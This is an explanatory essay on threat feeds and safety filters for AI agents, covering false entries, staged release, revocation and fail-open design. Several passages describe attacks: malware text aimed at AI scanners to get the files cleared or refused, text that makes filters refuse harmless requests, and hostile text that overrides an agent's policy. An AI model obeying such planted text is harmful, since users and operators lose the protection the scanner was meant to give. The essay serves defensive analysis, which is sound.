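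Sources can mislead a model even when nobody is trying to deceive it. In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 on threat analysts' everyday work. Contradictions between outdated and recent evidence accounted for failures in 17.5% of cases with general-purpose models and 9.7% with specialised security agents. Corrections to a feed create this kind of contradiction, since a withdrawal contradicts the original entry. MoltThreats avoids the problem by marking withdrawals in a separate field, so the model doesn't have to infer which of two conflicting texts is current.

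### Text aimed at the scanner

Malware authors have started to include text meant for the models that inspect their files. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a malware prototype from June 2025 with a passage intended to make an AI tool classify it as benign. Check Point's *AI Evasion* reports that this was the first documented case and that the attempt failed.

A later malicious npm package containing a similar passage reached more people, with 18,988 downloads reported by The Hacker News (2025). That number doesn't show that any AI scanner had cleared the package, since most of those who downloaded it may not have used one. Koi Security, which found the package, had trained its scanner to look for such text, so the passage helped expose the malware.

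JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* and Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* describe other malware that contains text on subjects models refuse to discuss. The scanner's safety filter then refuses the whole file, so the malicious code goes unread. A marketplace wrongly clears the file if it treats the refusal as an absence of findings, but can hold it for human review if it treats the refusal as a failed check. *From Shield to Target* (2026) showed that hostile text can also make a model take too long to answer, which leaves operators with the same choice.

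Researchers have also made safety filters refuse legitimate users' requests. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) found that planted text could make one widely used filter refuse over 97% of harmless requests, though it worked on fewer than 16% with GPT-4o. The two defences they tried left filters catching under 30% of harmful requests. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) reports success rates of 78 to 84% for similar attacks on filters that judge images and text together.

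Defences against the opposite error, clearing an attack as harmless, have improved more. In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026), a filter wrongly cleared 75% of attacks before additional training and between 1.2% and 2.0% afterwards, on types of attack that the training had not included. The trained filter wrongly flagged 5% of harmless structured content. This is good evidence that training can make a model much harder to mislead, at least by the attacks the researchers thought of, but the experiment did not involve threat feeds.

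### Fixed rules and exact matches

Another approach is to limit the text's influence, however well the model reads it. SHIELD.md does this with a fixed syntax for recommendations. Each recommendation starts with BLOCK, APPROVE or LOG. After that, nova-hunting allows only conditions that name a skill, part of a skill's name, a domain, the beginning of a web address, a file, or the location of a secret.

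A few lines of ordinary code could apply a rule that blocks any skill named recipe-box-sync. The code would return the same result whatever the description beside the rule said, even if it was addressed to the model, so the description could not affect the matching step. However, the code would also apply a false rule.

A language model currently does the comparing. nova-hunting warns that hostile text can try to override the policy, and that the model's record of its decisions is not a reliable audit. The planned version 1 would solve the override problem for matching. nova-hunting gives no figures for how often models follow the rules.

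A fixed syntax also limits what a curator can express. In PromptIntel's sample report about the fake weather tool, the recommendation applies when the skill's name contains certain words *and* the skill contacts the service for inspecting test messages. The syntax has OR but no AND, so a curator who kept to it could block the name, which would miss a renamed copy, or block the service for everyone. Adding AND would fix this example, but it would not help with some of PromptIntel's other sample rules, such as one that calls for approval when a tool requests access to stored settings, unless the software could recognise such a request without a model's judgment.

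*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that defences using a rule-based check were the most likely to refuse safe prompts, especially ambiguous ones. Its example of such a check scores how unusual a prompt's wording is, so the finding is a warning about rules used in place of judgment, not about matching an exact name.

### Separating the description from the decision

SHIELD.md's compact entries leave out the long description unless the agent needs it for matching. nova-hunting does this to save space, but it also removes most of the free text that could sway the model when it enforces the feed. Some free text remains because each entry keeps a short title, and the agent may fall back on searching the title and description. If ordinary code did that search, the feed could keep descriptions for human readers without showing them to the enforcing model. The benefit seems likely, but nova-hunting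 has not measured it.

Curators need the description because it tells them what to look for, but they can treat it as a list of claims to test. If a report says that recipe-box-sync opens the password file, a model can search the skill's code for where it does this and reject the claim if it finds nothing. Of the remedies specific to security knowledge, this one has the best experimental support, since the agents in *Poisoned Playbooks* rejected nearly every false claim that they could check in the code. The model still has to read a file that may have been written to mislead it, so a failure to find the behavior deserves less trust than a specific line of code that a maintainer can look up.

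Shafee and colleagues propose a broader fact-checker that would compare reports with official vulnerability records and look at the age and behaviour of the account that posted them. They have not built it and expect it to do little against large numbers of reworded true reports, since each would pass. Official records would also have no information on a brand-new skill.

Some claims cannot be confirmed or refuted from the files or any record, such as claims about what a remote server sent to one visitor. Park and colleagues recommend that an agent whose plan depends on such a claim look for more evidence or hand the decision to a person. A feed could follow the same advice by publishing the entry with a request for approval instead of a block.

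## Limiting the damage of a wrong entry

Some wrong entries will get through, however carefully an operator checks reports and reporters. The harm from a wrong entry depends on how many subscribers receive it, how often they use the listed item, and how long the operator takes to withdraw the entry. An operator can reduce all three without knowing in advance which entries are wrong.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

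Suppose agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are malicious. A rule that blocks 99% of the malicious actions and 0.1% of the harmless ones would make 99 correct blocks and about 1,000 wrong ones, so about 91% of its blocks would be wrong.

This is the base-rate problem. Attacks are so rare that even a tiny error rate on harmless actions produces more wrong blocks than correct ones. A rule that caught every attack would add only one correct block. To make half of the blocks correct, the developer would have to cut the error rate on harmless actions to about one in 10,000.

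A wrong entry in a threat feed matches constantly if it lists a popular service, but may never match anything if it lists an obscure program. *An IoC Carol*, a study by the security vendor Veriti, examined 21,215 IP addresses from 41 feeds. It classed 687 of them (3.2%) as benign, but those addresses accounted for 35.5% of the matches over 15 days. That is about 430 matches for each benign address, compared with 27 for each malicious one. Several of the benign addresses belonged to Google's and Amazon's cloud services, and five feeds listed an address of Cisco Umbrella, which is itself a security service.

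The percentages are rough. Veriti sells a remedy for this problem, could not classify about a fifth of the addresses, and relied partly on VirusTotal counts, which have the weaknesses of copied verdicts. But the imbalance is plausible, because legitimate services receive far more traffic than most attackers' servers.

### Counting the blocked actions

The expected number of actions that one wrong entry blocks is

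N × r × D

where N is the number of subscribers, r is the number of affected actions per subscriber per day, and D is the number of days until the operator revokes the entry. If 10,000 agents each use a wrongly listed service 20 times a day, and the operator takes eight hours to withdraw the entry, the total is 10,000 × 20 × 8/24, or about 66,700. Eight hours is also how long Microsoft needed to correct its wrong detections in March 2013.

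The formula is exact if every agent checks the feed before every action. Most agents fetch a copy at intervals, so they receive both the error and the correction late. If they fetch at regular intervals but start at random times, the expected total stays the same.

With a 48-hour fetch interval, as in MoltThreats, each agent has a one-in-six chance of fetching the feed during the eight hours that the wrong entry is in it. An agent that receives the entry keeps it until its next fetch, 48 hours later. The average block across all agents is therefore one-sixth of 48 hours, or eight hours, the same as before. In general, if the entry is in the feed for a time D and the fetch interval T is longer than D, an agent has a D/T chance of receiving the entry and the resulting block lasts T, so the average is D.

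| Interval between fetches | Agents affected | Time blocked | Blocked actions per affected agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10,000 | 8 hours | 6.7 | 66,700 |
| 24 hours | 3,333 | 24 hours | 20 | 66,700 |
| 48 hours | 1,667 | 48 hours | 40 | 66,700 |

With a longer interval, the same number of blocks therefore falls on fewer agents, each for longer. This may well be worse, because most people can put off a task for eight hours more easily than for two days. Fewer users also meet the error early on, so the operator may receive the first complaint later and take longer to withdraw the entry, which would increase both D and the total.

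The formula counts refusals, which only roughly measures lost work. An agent that retries a blocked download ten times adds ten to the total, while a single refusal at the start of a long job adds only one but can stop all of it.

### Three accidents without an attacker

On the morning of 31 January 2009, Google warned users that almost every site in its search results might harm their computers. Google applies this warning to a list of sites known to install malicious software. According to Google's explanation in The Next Web's *Google Broke Because of Human Error* (2009), someone had entered a single slash in an update to the list, and the software matched the slash to every web address.

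The update spread through Google's systems between 6:27 and 6:40 a.m. Pacific time. Engineers restored the old file, and the warnings disappeared between 7:10 and 7:25, so each user saw them for about 40 minutes. Google promised stronger checks on the file. Google first wrote that it got the list from the non-profit StopBadware, but it says it maintains the list itself in the corrected version quoted by Data Center Knowledge. StopBadware helps with the criteria and the procedure for getting a site removed.

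The security company CrowdStrike had a more destructive accident on 19 July 2024. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released an update to its detection rules at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. The update crashed the Windows computers that received it. Computers that were offline throughout those 78 minutes were not affected.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of inputs. A new type of detection rule had 21 input fields, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed at first, because the tests and the earliest rules accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never had to read it. One of the new rules required a specific value in that field, and the software tried to read a value that wasn't there. CrowdStrike's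 automatic validator had approved the rule because it was designed to expect 21 values.

This update shows the limits of revocation, although none of its rules had listed a harmless program as a threat. The faulty file reached customers by the same route as correct detection rules. Withdrawing it prevented further crashes but did not repair the computers that had already crashed. CrowdStrike reported about 99% of its Windows sensors online on 29 July, ten days later. When an entry does lasting damage, D has to include the repair time.

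SpamCop, a spam blocklist run by Cisco, failed in January 2021 because its domain expired. A mail server checks SpamCop by looking up the sender's IP address under the domain bl.spamcop.net, and any answer means that the address is listed. BleepingComputer's report *SpamCop Anti-spam Service Suffers An Outage After Its Domain Expired* (2021) explains that the expired domain went to a parking service, which answered every lookup, so every sender appeared to be a spammer to mail servers that used the list.

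Cisco renewed the domain on 31 January, the day after it expired. BleepingComputer puts the renewal at about 1 p.m. Eastern time, but the registration record quoted in the forum thread *Domain spamcop.net expired* (2021) shows a change two hours earlier. Some servers kept rejecting mail because they had stored the wrong answers, but the list was working again by Monday morning. Two companies whose products used the list confirmed the cause, but Cisco had not confirmed it or answered BleepingComputer's questions.

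Nine years earlier, *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012) had warned that if a blocklist's domain lapsed, a different party would gain control over its users' mail filtering. It also described a test for a broken list. A working list never includes 127.0.0.1, the address that every computer uses for itself, so a server that finds it listed should stop trusting the list. Genuine listings also return an address beginning with 127, so a server can ignore any other answer. One contributor to the forum thread blamed mail services for not making that second check.

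An agent feed could include similar test entries, one that must always match and one that must never match. Checking them would detect a feed that lists everything or nothing, but would miss an individual false entry.

### Limiting how many subscribers receive an error

In a staged release, an operator sends a new entry to a small group of agents, watches the results, then extends it to larger groups. This reduces N for any error found early. If only 100 of the 10,000 agents receive the wrong entry in the first eight hours, it blocks about 670 actions instead of 66,700.

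CrowdStrike already released its software in stages before July 2024. It tried new versions on its own computers, then released them to early adopters, and let other customers stay one or two versions behind. Its detection rules skipped these stages because they were data, not program code. CrowdStrike has since added stages for the rules, with a waiting period after each, and lets customers decide where and when to install the rules.

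Google made a very similar mistake in June 2025 with Service Control, the system that checks customers' requests against policies and quotas. According to Google's report, quoted in Willison (2025), the company had introduced new code region by region, but the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived. When one arrived with blank fields, Google's systems copied it worldwide within seconds, and Service Control crashed everywhere. Google also said that it would have caught the problem in testing if it could have switched the new feature on gradually, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*. It promised to spread such data in steps in future, even where the business needs it everywhere almost at once. Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough*, considered this the most important of the published remedies.

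The stages have to last longer than it takes to notice an error. Google also spread its 2009 update gradually, but over only 13 minutes, so the error reached every user before anyone corrected it. The first users kept seeing the warnings for about half an hour after the last stage.

Even long stages will miss errors about rarely used items. If one agent in 1,000 uses a particular skill, there is a 90% chance that none of the first 100 agents does, and the entry then passes the first stage without a complaint. Staged release is therefore good at catching errors that would stop a lot of work, but poor at protecting a small developer whom an attacker has targeted. It also leaves most subscribers unprotected from real threats while they wait. An operator could skip the stages for critical threats, but would then have to check the severity rating as carefully as the threat itself.

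Subscribers can reduce N by overriding the feed. During the SpamCop failure, Sophos' *Advisory* (2021) told customers to temporarily remove the list from their email settings. HetrixTools (2021), a service that alerts people when a blocklist includes their addresses, noticed an unusual jump in SpamCop listings, switched the list off, and restored it the next day. An agent's owner could likewise set a limit that suspends a feed when it suddenly starts blocking far more actions than usual. A real outbreak might also trigger the limit, so someone should look at the matches before disregarding the feed.

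PromptIntel tells MoltThreats users to maintain a local override. A person in a hurry may use it to bypass a correct block. A one-day exception for a single item is safer than turning off the feed, which also removes protection against every other threat it lists.

### Limiting what an entry can stop

In a log-only trial, the software records each action that an entry would have blocked but lets it proceed. This reduces r to zero during the trial and measures what r would have been. In the running example, eight hours of logging would produce 66,700 records and no wrongful blocks. That many matches with one new entry should itself make an operator suspicious.

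A reviewer also needs to look at what matched. With the rule from the base-rate example, a random sample of 100 matches would contain about nine real attacks and 91 harmless actions. From this, the reviewer could see that the rule was not ready to block actions by itself, even though it had caught nearly all the attacks.

CrowdStrike now sells AIDR, a product that checks the actions of AI agents. Its documentation, Pangea's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collectors*, recommends starting with monitoring and adding blocks once the customer has identified the risks. MoltThreats users receive similar advice. But a single monitoring trial after installing a feed tests only the entries published by then, so each later entry needs its own trial.

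The main drawback of a trial is that real attacks go unblocked until it ends. A subscriber who keeps records of past actions can avoid some of this delay by testing a new entry against last month's records and enforcing it the same day if it matches nothing unexpected. This works less well for newly released software, which won't appear in the records.

A never-block list holds items that the feed must not block automatically, so r is zero for them. Lewis and Sergeant recommend safeguards against accidentally listing reserved addresses, and mention a popular automated blocklist that permanently excluded those addresses. A check against even a very short never-block list would have caught Google's slash entry, because the slash matched every site on the list.

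The Veriti figures suggest that such a list is worth maintaining. If the benign classifications are right, protecting 687 addresses would have removed more than a third of all matches. However, attackers also rent space on large cloud services, and the popularity ranking that Quad9 once used as an allowlist included thousands of harmful domains. Sending a disputed entry to a reviewer is therefore better than rejecting it outright. The reviewer may be able to narrow a block on a whole shared service to one page.

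### Shortening an error's life

An expiry date limits D. In the running example, a wrong entry that lasts a week blocks 1.4 million actions, while one that expires after a day blocks 200,000. The subscriber's own software can apply the date, so an agent that loses contact with the feed will still drop the entry on time.

Lewis and Sergeant advise matching the expiry date to the kind of evidence. An automated list that detects spam quickly can let entries expire very soon, because it will soon list an active spammer again. Entries based on more stable facts, such as a known criminal's ownership of a domain, can last much longer, and operators should periodically review anything they added by hand. In the engineers' experience, some automated lists had higher error rates for addresses they had not recently seen misbehaving. An IP address may have a new owner by then, but a malicious file with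 a particular hash stays malicious, so it makes sense for an agent feed to let IP address entries expire sooner than file entries.

Revocation shortens D further, especially if the operator distributes withdrawals faster than new entries. Suppose the agents in the example still fetch new entries every 48 hours but check for withdrawals every hour. As before, 1,667 agents receive the wrong entry. On average, they have had it for four hours when the operator withdraws it, and they keep it for another half hour. The total is 1,667 × 20 × 4.5/24, or about 6,250 blocked actions, compared with 66,700.

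Most of that reduction depends on new entries arriving slowly, which also delays protection from real threats. If agents fetched new entries every hour as well, the total would return to about 66,700. A mistaken withdrawal would also spread quickly, so withdrawals need as much care as new entries.

Operators sometimes have to withdraw many entries at once. Lewis and Sergeant describe a case in which one of a popular blocklist's data sources went wrong. The blocklist's operators disconnected the source, deleted every entry it had produced, and published an explanation. Operators can do this only if they have recorded where each entry came from. If they merge reports and discard their origins, they would have to examine the entries one by one.

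Appeals matter most when an error affects too few people for monitoring to detect it. Lewis and Sergeant say that operators should answer a removal request within two days and must do so within seven. They recommend a private way to make requests and several administrators, in case one is on holiday. They also warn operators not to let their own blocklist filter out the complaint, and they rule out charging for removal, which they consider perilously close to extortion.

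Two days was a reasonable target for volunteers who ran email lists, but in the running example a two-day delay would allow 400,000 wrongful blocks. An agent feed could change a disputed block to a request for human approval while a maintainer investigates. Work could then continue if a person approved it, and a malicious developer could not immediately regain access to every agent just by filing an appeal.

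Some email lists go further and remove any address on request. This works because they will detect and list a real spammer again almost at once, and they limit how often anyone can request removal. The same policy would be dangerous for a feed like MoltThreats, because if the maintainers removed a true entry for a malicious skill, other agents would have to encounter the skill and report it again before the protection returned.

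### What a signature proves

A feed's operator can sign each update with a private key so subscribers' software can detect forged or altered updates. This stops someone who takes over a server or network connection from inserting entries, unless they also have the key.

Signing would have prevented the SpamCop failure if mail servers had required it, because the parking service could not have signed its answers. It would not have prevented the other two accidents, because CrowdStrike and Google distributed the faulty files themselves, and both files would have passed a signature check. A wrong entry also passes the check if the operator added it by mistake or because they believed a false report.

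An old update still has a valid signature, so if a subscriber receives last week's list again, its software may accept every entry, including those the operator has since withdrawn. To prevent this, the operator needs to include a date or version number in the signed data, and the subscriber's software has to reject any list older than the one it already has.

### When the check is unavailable

Operators also have to decide what an agent does when it gets no verdict. It can continue (failing open) or stop (failing closed).

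Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a product for building AI agents, lets an organisation connect an outside system that approves or blocks each tool before the agent uses it. When Microsoft introduced this feature in September 2025, the outside system had one second to respond, after which the agent "assumes approval and continues". Microsoft's guide for administrators, which still labels the feature a preview, confirms this default but also describes a setting that makes the agent block the request if the system returns an error or doesn't respond in time. The guide for developers mentions only the default.

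The base-rate example shows why an agent might fail open. If the check is unavailable for 1% of the 1,000,000 actions, those 10,000 actions include one attack on average. Failing closed stops that attack along with 9,999 harmless actions, while failing open lets them all through. For ordinary office work, few organisations would accept so many interruptions to stop one attack.

After its 2025 outage, Google likewise committed to making Service Control fail open, so that customers' requests would go through even if a check failed. Ventrata reproduced this commitment on its status page. Google's decision is a weaker precedent than it looks, because Service Control enforces quotas as well as policies, and letting a customer briefly exceed a quota usually does less harm than letting an agent hand over its passwords.

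The case for failing closed is strongest when a single action could do serious damage. One stolen password or fraudulent payment may do more harm than 10,000 short delays. The calculation above also assumes that outages are unrelated to attacks. If an attacker can make the check unavailable, a much larger share of the actions during an outage may be malicious, and an agent that fails open would run them unchecked.

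An organisation can choose different behaviour for different actions. It could let an agent read a public web page without a verdict but require a person's approval before the agent sends money or opens a file of passwords. An agent with a local copy of the feed can also keep using that copy until the entries expire. It would miss new threats and might keep enforcing a few withdrawn entries, but it would still block the threats already listed in the copy.

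None of this works unless the software recognises that a check has failed. Mail servers that used SpamCop were set up to fail open, accepting a message if the lookup returned nothing. When SpamCop's domain expired, a parking service answered the lookups, and the servers took its answers to mean that every sender was on the blocklist.
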